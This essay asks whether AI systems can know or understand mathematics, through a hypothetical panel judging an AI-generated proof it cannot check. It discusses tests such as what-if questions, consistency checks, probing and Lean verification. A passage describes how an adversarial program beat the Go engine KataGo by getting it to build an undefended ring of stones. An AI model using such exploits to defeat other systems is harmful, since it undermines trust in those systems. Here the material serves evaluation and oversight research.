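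They list seven differences between human judgement and this process. For instance, people begin from what they perceive, reason about causes, and can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgement. A model has to produce another token regardless. In their view, even "I'm not sure" is only more text, not a sign that the model has registered its own uncertainty.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating claims. A user in this condition feels that she knows the answer without having judged it. Epistemia can occur even when every answer is correct, because the problem is that nobody has evaluated the answers. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the system hasn't evaluated them either, since it has "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". They conclude that it cannot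 form, hold or revise beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever call arguments of this general kind a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a language model may predict text and also do much else. The comparison with a random walk describes how a program draws tokens, but it leaves out how the model computes their probabilities. Othello-GPT also produces its moves one token at a time, and the probe suggests it keeps track of the board as it does so.

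Cappelen and Dever also deny that a system's mistakes show that it has no mind. Children make things up and refuse to defend them, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This is a good answer to critics who point to false or bizarre outputs, but not to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose complaint would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

Their claim that models have nowhere to test or withdraw anything is harder to assess. ChatGPT appears to withdraw a claim when it corrects itself about Evans's book. They say that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text. But a person who defends a claim also produces more sentences, and what matters is whether the evidence affects which sentences she produces. Pointing out that a model's defence is just more text therefore doesn't settle whether anything inside the model makes that text respond to evidence.

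A system that sends each lemma to a proof checker and drops those that fail can test its claims, although the testing happens outside the trained model. The checker rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues seem wrong, at least about proof checkers, to think that adding tools makes a system more convincing rather than more knowing. This doesn't help the panel, though, because their system is the trained model alone and there is no version of its argument that a computer could check.

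### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends the more modest view that language models can have tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and helps to produce its behaviour, even though nobody has written the rule into it. This falls between two extremes. Some older AI systems had explicit knowledge, because programmers stored rules in them and the systems looked the rules up. Other systems may merely behave as though they followed a rule. For example, if a program correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointed ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat".

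Davies gave three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: inputs with a common meaning go through a common mechanism. For example, a single mechanism contributes to every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is. A system that had memorised each question and answer separately would not meet this condition.
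- Syntactic structure: inputs with a common meaning share a feature that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks, which include language models, could not meet the last condition. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no exact feature. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to the same processing, and that language models place words with similar meanings close together.

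For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues, who located where a model seemed to store certain facts and then changed them. If researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also generates text in which someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one memorised sentence would not affect other outputs in this way. Budding considers the evidence convincing but preliminary.

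Budding acknowledges that there is controversy over whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. People can follow a rule of grammar without the concepts to state it. They may use the rule only to form sentences, whereas a belief can affect almost anything they do. She leaves open whether a system with tacit knowledge has knowledge in any stronger sense.

There is another reason to doubt that it does. After the edit, the model meets Davies's conditions for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin just as well as it used to meet them for Paris. Tacit knowledge is therefore not factive. If the panel found that their system tacitly knew a lemma, they could not infer that it was true.

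Causal systematicity, the use of one mechanism across related cases, seems relevant to whether a system grasps a subject. A system that had stored forty proofs from its training data would have no common mechanism for them. If one mechanism handled divisibility in all forty, this would be some evidence that the system connects the parts of the subject, whether or not it believes anything about them.

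### What researchers thought in 2024

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people. About half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents' answers to three of the questions, excluding undecided and other responses, were as follows.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do large language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
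| Can they have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| Should we define knowledge in the same way for humans and non-humans? | 30% yes, 33% no | 34% yes, 44% no |

Most people in both groups agreed that non-human entities can know things, although some may have been thinking of animals. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and university contacts, so the percentages may not represent either profession. The survey is from 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. That might change the minds of people who thought the models made too many mistakes, but not of philosophers who think models lack intentions.

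Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge. They read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then said how far they agreed with a statement based on each definition. The most popular definition among philosophers was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue; 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The least popular definition, which was meant to be Williamson's, was rejected by 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists.

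Fierro and colleagues turn Williamson's view into a test by proposing that a model knows p if and only if it includes p in its "knowledge bank". If the bank is the whole model, the model knows whatever it outputs. If the bank is a separate component for things the model knows, researchers would have to find it, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. They recommend using other definitions because the first reading does not distinguish what a model knows from what it believes.

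That is a good reason to reject the test but not Williamson's view. He denies that knowledge has a definition of this kind, and he holds that nobody can know what is false. The test, however, implies that a model with "Hamburg is the capital of Germany" in its bank would know this. A better test, suggested by his requirement of safety, would be whether the model could easily have been wrong. Fierro and colleagues mention that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". Such a model could easily have been wrong, so on Williamson's view it probably doesn't know the capital even when it answers correctly.

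Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3, a model from Meta, about platypuses. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires a true belief to be consistent with the believer's other beliefs, Llama 3 does not know that platypuses are mammals. But when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, its explanation described platypuses as unusual mammals that lay eggs, and they concluded that it met another definition, justified true belief. The first verdict seems harsh, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals generally don't, and many of them know about the platypus.

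### If the system has no beliefs

If the panel's system has no beliefs, then, like the bowling ball, it neither knows that the conjecture is true nor is ignorant of it, and a critic can't use steps 3 and 4 against it.

The critic could argue instead that nothing without beliefs can understand. Most accounts of understanding would support this, since they require knowledge or true belief. Dellsén's account does not, because it requires only that someone grasp an explanation and accept it as a basis for reasoning. However, he describes acceptance as adopting a policy, which seems to require intentions. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that language models have no intentions, the system would not meet this condition either. A defender could weaken the condition so that the system needs only to use the explanation systematically in its reasoning. The system might then qualify without believing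 or intending anything, but it is less clear that this deserves to be called understanding.

A system whose outputs mean nothing cannot explain anything, so it lacks several of the abilities on Hills's list, even though the list's focus on what someone can do might also seem to suit a system without beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about outputs, so the system's internal states, which are Goldstein and Levinstein's main interest, could still represent how the lemmas depend on one another.

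None of these reasons for denying that the system has beliefs depends on the panel's inability to check its answer. If the system has no beliefs, it also did not know that the theorems in its forty short proofs were true, even though the panel verified every proof.

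## Testing for understanding when the answers cannot be checked

Even if AI systems can understand things, with or without beliefs, the panel still has to find out whether their system understands why the conjecture holds, and they can't do this by checking the argument. They can question the system about parts of number theory where they can work out the answers themselves. They can also look for contradictions among answers they can't work out, examine what happens inside the system, or try to learn something from it that helps them elsewhere.

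The value of this evidence depends partly on whether understanding consists in what a system can do or in what is inside it, a question Chen and colleagues leave open. Even if understanding is an ability, nobody can observe all of it, so on either view the panel's forty proofs are evidence of something beyond the proofs themselves.

### What-if questions

LOOK-UP, the program that stores past observations of falling objects in a table, scored higher than EQUATION on a test that suited its table. But only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that isn't in the table. What-if questions work similarly, because people can vary a problem in far more ways than a system could have stored. They also fit Woodward's account of grasp.

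For example, one of the forty short proofs might show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Given any list of such primes, the proof multiplies them together, multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1. The result leaves a remainder of 3, so at least one of its prime factors must too, and that factor can't be on the list. The panel can then ask whether a similar argument works for primes that leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't, because a number can leave a remainder of 1 when none of its prime factors do, as with 21, which is 3 times 7. This question appears in textbooks, so a system might have stored the answer, but number theorists can easily invent less familiar ones.

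A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers can test a few things and infer the rest. Exams for AI systems often rely on the same inference. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is safe only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept would answer all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it passes the keystone but still gets the concept wrong. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and acknowledged when asked that it didn't.

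Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. They also misjudged whether an example fitted such a concept about 27% of the time. The published failure rate for this last task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that pure guessing would score 1.

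That is still a lot of mistakes for models that could define nearly every concept. However, many people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one, so failing to produce an example does not always show an inhuman misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's scores. Some of the correct answers are also debatable. For the psychological biases, experts had to decide whether Reddit posts by people wondering if they were overreacting showed a particular bias.

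Making the keystone harder improved the results only modestly. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues required a model to judge several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before they looked at its next ten judgements. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. The problem with inferring use from definition doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. If the panel finds that its system can define every term in the conjecture, it has learned little about what the system can do with those terms.

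### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The panel's forty proofs are better evidence than definitions, because a proof uses concepts. But a system can use concepts successfully in one task and fail to carry them over to another, as a well-known case from astronomy shows. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. This force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

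In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It then predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

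Next they trained the model further to report the force on a planet instead of its next position. This should have been an easy change if the model had been using Newton's law all along. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. The search produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

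The comparison is slightly uneven because the simple method received the masses and positions directly, while the transformer had to work from a list of positions. Still, the transformer could already extract what it needed from such a list to predict the orbit. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relied on rules of thumb that worked for one task but didn't carry over to the next.

They also tested three language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. In a single solar system the masses stay the same, so the force is k/r² for some fixed number k. Anyone who recognised this could have calculated k from one of the ten values, and then the other 440 forces. Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law presumably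 appeared many times in their training data. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces, so a physics student might have missed the connection too.

### What twenty correct answers show

Suppose that the panel put twenty what-if questions to their system, all of them in areas where they can work out the answers, and it gets every one right. Before they started, they thought that three hypotheses were equally likely:

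- The system understands number theory, including the parts that the panel cannot check. It would then answer each question correctly with a probability of 95%.
- The system uses shortcuts, meaning patterns that usually lead to the right answer. It would then be right 80% of the time.
- The system understands only the part of number theory that the panel can check. It would then be right 95% of the time, since all the questions come from that part.

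To update these probabilities, the panel work out how likely twenty correct answers would be on each hypothesis. For a system that understands, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.358. For one that uses shortcuts, it is 0.80²⁰, or about 0.012. Because the three hypotheses started equally likely, the panel can divide each result by the total for all three, which is about 0.729.

| Hypothesis | One correct answer | Twenty correct answers | Probability afterwards |
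|---|---|---|---|
| Understands all of it | 95% | 35.8% | 49% |
| Uses shortcuts | 80% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Understands only the checkable part | 95% | 35.8% | 49% |

The twenty answers have nearly ruled out shortcuts. After another twenty, the probability of shortcuts would fall to about 0.05%. But the other two hypotheses would remain equally probable even after a thousand questions, because they predict exactly the same answers to anything the panel can check.

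The hypothesis that the system understands only the checkable part is plausible because developers can most easily train a system on questions that have known answers. It would not be surprising if the system were much better at those. The orbit model, a simple example, did extremely well at the task its developers could score and then failed at a closely related one.

The calculation also assumes that a system with shortcuts makes its mistakes independently, which may be wrong. Suppose its shortcuts always work in four areas of number theory and never work in a fifth. It would be right 80% of the time overall. But if all twenty questions came from a single area, chosen at random, it would have an 80% chance of getting every one right, compared with about 36% for a system that understands. Twenty correct answers would then raise the probability that the system uses shortcuts from a third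 to about 53%. So the panel should ask about many different topics, because twenty variations on one proof would provide much less evidence.

### Looking for contradictions

The panel can learn something even from answers they cannot check. Suppose the system says how many primes below some enormous number have a certain property, then gives a smaller count for an even larger number. The panel may not know either correct count, but they know that at least one of the answers is wrong.

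*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed tests of this kind for systems that outperform the people who judge them. The tests found contradictions in three areas. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI system acting as a judge refused a defendant bail but granted it once the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record. An overseer can tell that at least one of these bail decisions is wrong without knowing whether the defendant should get bail.

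Contradictions also give the panel a minimum error rate. Suppose the panel asks 100 pairs of questions, with no question in more than one pair, and the answers contradict each other in 12 pairs. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 12 of the 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong. In general, if a proportion c of the pairs contain a contradiction, at least c/2 of the answers are wrong. There is no corresponding maximum. Someone who places every event in Roman history ten years too late will get every date wrong but never contradict herself about which of two battles came first.

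A system can also pass one consistency test and fail another. In one experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In another experiment, the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then marked their own answers. The researchers sometimes asked for a slightly wrong answer, which the model should then have marked wrong. This time o3-mini's marks conflicted with its answers in about a third of cases.

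One of the conflicts also shows why contradictions can be hard to interpret. A model from Anthropic wrote that two people were third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, then marked this correct answer wrong. Someone who knew nothing about cousins could have told only that the model had made a mistake in either the answer or the marking.

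Some faults appear only when somebody looks for them. By 2022, Go programs had been stronger than any human player for years. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the best. Amateurs could defeat their program, but it regularly beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo didn't defend until too late. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and used it to beat top programs himself. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this type, which helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat it.

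Millions of ordinary games had not exposed this weakness. The panel's forty questions are the mathematical equivalent of ordinary games, so the panel might do better to ask someone to look for questions that make the system fail. Go players had an advantage over the panel, though, because everyone could see that KataGo had lost.

### Right actions and right explanations

The panel might also ask the system to explain itself. A good explanation seems to show more than a correct answer, and a system that can give one ought to be able to act on it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments in which a model sometimes explained well but failed to act on its explanation, and sometimes acted successfully without explaining well. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check.

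In one task, Claude had to make short programs run faster by changing how a compiler, the software that turns code into processor instructions, handled them. In each round it saw rough measurements of what the processor was doing, proposed a reason why the program was slow, made one of 12 types of change and saw the result. In the other task, it adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network, choosing from 24 types of change. Here it could see directly how well the training was going.

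Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting the training of a network | 60% | 90% |

With one program, Claude proposed a change that would let the processor handle several numbers at once, and said it would help because the processor would fetch data from slower memory less often. The program ran slightly faster, by 1.27% at best, but the processor fetched data from slower memory just as often as before, so the change had worked for some other reason. In the training task, Claude correctly worked out that an earlier change had made training unstable, but its remedy didn't work and the network's results got worse.

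Chacón Sartori concludes that a system understands something only if its successful actions come from its correct explanations. The case of Irina, who lands her jump every time but is wrong about how she does it, supports a similar conclusion. However, the numbers are less reliable than they look. The network task seems to have run for only ten rounds, so 60% and 90% would mean six and nine rounds. In a side experiment on how many earlier rounds Claude should see, the average success rate of its actions on the programs never exceeded 33.3%, which is hard to reconcile with 72%. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much Claude could observe, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges.

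Even so, the experiments ran between December 2025 and January 2026, on much stronger models than those that defined literary terms but misapplied them. They suggest that there was still a gap between what models could explain and what they could do. Making the models reason for longer cut the rate of mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20%, but did not make the programs run any faster. Newer models may improve at both, or only at making their explanations match their actions.

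A proof is itself the explanation, but a system could still be right that a conjecture is true and give an argument that has nothing to do with why it is true. It might, for example, have picked up on patterns in thousands of similar conjectures. If mathematicians later confirmed the conjecture in another way, the panel should not treat this as confirming the system's argument.

### Looking inside the system

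All these tests rely on the system's outputs. Its internal workings may be more informative, because the panel could examine them while the system works on the conjecture itself.

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding that such research might reveal in a language model. Conceptual understanding involves a single internal feature that responds to something in its many forms, such as a feature for a famous bridge that responds whether the text is in English or Japanese. State-of-the-world understanding involves connecting such features to represent how things stand and tracking changes, as Othello-GPT seems to do with the board. Principled understanding involves a compact mechanism that produces many facts the system would otherwise have to store one by one. For example, small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is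 2, first memorised the sums in their training data and later developed a general method of adding.

The panel would most like to find principled understanding. But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model can use several mechanisms side by side, so a general method may operate alongside cruder ones. Finding the general method in the model would not show that the model had used it on page 19,000.

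Research on the orbit model shows that results can depend heavily on what investigators look for. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the model's failure to learn Newton's law partly to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

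They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Applying Newton's law requires only two, because two positions close together in time show where a planet is and how fast it is moving. They used probes like the one in the Othello-GPT study to find out what the model had learned. The table gives the approximate R² for each type of quantity.

| Positions the model could see | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
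|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given only two positions in an orbit represented forces almost exactly. A model given a hundred seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler would have. The second model predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Choosing between the models by their predictions would therefore have meant picking the one further from Newtonian mechanics.

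Whether the ellipse-fitting model understands orbits depends on what about them it is meant to understand. It seems to have some grasp of where planets go. A good what-if question would be what happens if a second star passes close by. The planet would leave its ellipse, and only a model that worked with forces would have much basis for an answer. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that has found the underlying law would cope with such unfamiliar cases.

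A researcher who had probed the ellipse-fitting model only for forces would have got fairly good scores, the 0.9s in the table, and might have concluded that it had learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several different descriptions of the world can be read from a model's activity, a probe cannot show which one the model uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the world. In Othello, probes give different results depending on whether researchers label the discs as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

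Vafa and colleagues' work on Othello complicates the case for Othello-GPT. They trained several models on lists of moves, and nearly all the moves the models produced were legal. They then trained the models further to predict the whole board. The models often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the models had tracked what they needed to choose a legal move rather than the board itself. Still, they had learned something useful about the board. After a little more training, a transformer already trained on Othello could identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started untrained.

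Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by changing the model's internal state, as they did in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Even if the model uses it, the information may be wrong. Chen and colleagues mention a model that predicted taxi routes well, even though the map researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets.

The panel would also not know exactly what to probe for. Liu and colleagues did, because they already knew Newton's law, but nobody knows why the conjecture holds, if it does, so nobody can say what a system that understood this would have inside it. The panel could still look for the parts they do understand, for example by testing whether the system handles divisibility in the 30,000 pages with the same mechanism it uses in the short proofs. If it does, that is evidence that its understanding extends beyond what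 they can check. If it switches to a mechanism that mainly imitates the style of long arguments, that is strong evidence against this.

### Concepts that people can learn

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford have found a way to look for ideas inside a system without knowing in advance what they are. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) applies this method to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. The researchers wanted to know whether AlphaZero had ideas about chess that people lacked and whether people could learn them.

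Their method had four stages:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for simple patterns that went with a plan lasting several moves.
2. They kept only patterns that contained something present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
3. They tried to teach each pattern to another AI program that didn't have it, and kept those that helped the program to choose better moves.
4. They turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's best grandmasters, including former world champions.

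In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the edge of the board to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters first tried puzzles like this by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried more puzzles. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn early which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero, which never had human teachers, combines ideas more freely.

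Four people is a small sample, and comparing their scores only with their own earlier scores doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Even if they did learn new ideas from AlphaZero, it doesn't immediately follow that AlphaZero understands chess. People also learn from textbooks, which understand nothing, but a textbook's ideas come from an author who understood them. Nobody gave AlphaZero its ideas about regrouping, so if those ideas amount to an understanding of chess, no author can be credited with it. Someone who thinks understanding requires beliefs or consciousness could reply that nobody understood these ideas until the grandmasters did.

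A panel member could try something similar by learning a technique from the early chapters, where the notation is still familiar, and using it to solve a smaller problem in a way her colleagues can check. Dongryul Kim's experience with the OpenAI proof that simplified his research is an informal example. Her success would show that the pages contain at least one sound and useful idea, which a system that only imitated long arguments would be unlikely to produce. She would also understand something she didn't before, which none of the other tests would achieve. But she would learn little about page 19,000 from a good technique on page 200. Chess experts can watch AlphaZero win with its strange plans, whereas the panel would only know that the technique works where they had used it.

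### Answers recorded now and checked later

The panel needs questions on which the two hypotheses left at 49% predict different results. The answers must be ones that the panel can check later but not when it asks the questions.

Suppose the panel choose ten yes-or-no questions that they cannot yet answer, record the system's answers and wait. If the system understands number theory as a whole, it should again be right 95% of the time. If it understands only the checkable part or relies on shortcuts, suppose it can only guess and is right 50% of the time. Some years later, mathematicians have settled all ten, and the system was right every time. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the system understands number theory as a whole, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, if it was guessing. The probability that it understands number theory as a whole therefore rises from 49% to about 99.8%.

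With eight correct answers out of ten, the probability that the system understands would rise only to about 62%. A system that understands, and is therefore right 95% of the time, would rarely make two mistakes in ten, so this score is not much more likely if the system understands than if it guesses. The result also depends on how often a guessing system is assumed to be right. A system without understanding might be right about most conjectures just by saying they are true, since mathematicians tend to propose conjectures they have reason to believe. The panel should therefore include plausible claims that may well be false.

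They would also have to fix the questions and answers in advance and count every question that gets settled. Even then, the questions that mathematicians settle within a few years are probably easier than the ones they don't. If the system understands moderately hard problems but not the hardest, it could do well on the ten questions and still be wrong about the conjecture.

Developers could avoid some of the waiting by training a system only on mathematics published before, say, 1990, and asking it about questions that mathematicians settled afterwards. The answers already exist, but the system could not have read them. This would test a different system from the panel's, so the developers would have to argue that the two are alike in the relevant ways.

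Outside mathematics, the wait is often shorter. A hospital that uses a system to predict strokes over ten years can check the first year's predictions once that year ends. The results are only partial evidence about the later years, since the system might recognise patients already in danger without understanding what slowly damages an artery. But the hospital can record all ten years of predictions at the start and compare them with what happens each year. By the fifth year it will know much more about whether to trust the predictions for the tenth, provided it hasn't replaced the system.

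## What overseers can conclude from partial checks and from trust

If the panel does not want to wait years for other mathematicians to settle the conjecture, it could look for a way to verify the answer without following the argument, or accept the answer on trust.

### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a proof assistant, every definition is explicit and every step must follow one of a few fixed rules. A small checker, called the kernel, rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule, so nobody needs to follow the overall argument to check it. If Lean accepted a version of the 30,000 pages, the panel would have to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

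They would also have to check that the author hadn't assumed the hard part as an extra axiom, or skipped it with the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim provisionally without a proof. Lean lists any such assumptions on request, but it can't check whether the final statement means what its author intended.

For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 29 and 31 do. Someone might formalise it as the statement that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. On paper that is a correct version of the conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean evaluates 11 − 97 as 0, and any two different primes satisfy the inequality if p is the smaller one. Lean would therefore accept a very short proof of this statement, even though the proof would have no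 bearing on twin primes.

A number theorist who knew Lean's conventions would notice the mistake, but only if they checked. Four days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Outsiders could not make this check on OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory. The company said it had finished a Lean version on 16 October, but *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematician Peter Woit, complains that the announcement did not explain what it meant for the theory to "exist". Woit first wondered whether the proof covered only a small region of space. He then agreed with a reader that OpenAI seemed to be claiming the existence part of the prize problem, which covers all of space.

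Even if the final statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the Cambridge team's paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, gives the example of Lemma 8.6, which is stronger in the written version than in the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the Lean code states it correctly. But a mathematician who reads the written paper to understand the theorem may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

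*Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests giving every notion in the written proof one formal definition with the same name, and every lemma its own formal counterpart. Readers could then compare the two versions piece by piece. They would still have to do this themselves, because versions with the same structure can differ in meaning.

### "Simon says"

Appel and Haken announced their computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had always expected people to be able to survey a proof. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's cases, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment with a machine.

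Tymoczko imagined a genius called Simon among Martian mathematicians. Simon proves many results that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to survey, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought that appeals to a computer were much the same, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

The panel is in much the same position as the Martians. Lean would improve that position, because if Simon had to put his proofs through a kernel, his colleagues would no longer need to take his word for them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that the proof assistant Coq had checked. His readers have to trust a small kernel that has also checked a great many other proofs, instead of Appel and Haken's programs, which were written for a single problem.

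Tymoczko's philosophical point still holds, since people who use Lean rely on a machine working properly. But people who read proofs rely on their eyesight and memory, and someone who read ten pages a day for eight years would probably make more mistakes than Lean's kernel.

Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians came to accept the Appel–Haken proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. An AI system's proof may come with no strategy that anybody understands, even if Lean has checked it.

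Gonthier took years to produce a formal version. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more to formalise and verify it. The panel should therefore request a Lean version first.

### A collection that is only partly verified

Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the 372 main results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also repaired 14 others. Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos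 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

More errors may turn up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. In August the company had released only ten results, each with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026).

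An overseer can't conclude from 42% of the results passing that the rest are probably fine too. That would be reasonable if OpenAI had chosen at random which results to formalise. But nobody can complete a faithful Lean version of a flawed proof, so any flawed proofs must be among the rest.

The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures. Suppose the model solved 300 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent proofs, or about 20%, would be wrong. If it had solved 300 out of only 1,000 problems, with the same 2% rate on the rest, 14 of 314 would be wrong, or about 4%. The model is equally prone to error in both cases, but an unverified proof from the first collection is more than four times as likely to be wrong.

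### Questioning a prover

Computer scientists have worked out how a weak checker can verify what a much more powerful one tells her, even if she doesn't trust it. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier by answering her questions. Suppose the prover claims that two networks, each with 1,000 points joined by lines, are really different, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. There are far too many relabellings for her to try them all. Instead, she does this:

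1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. She shuffles the labels on its points and sends the result to the prover.
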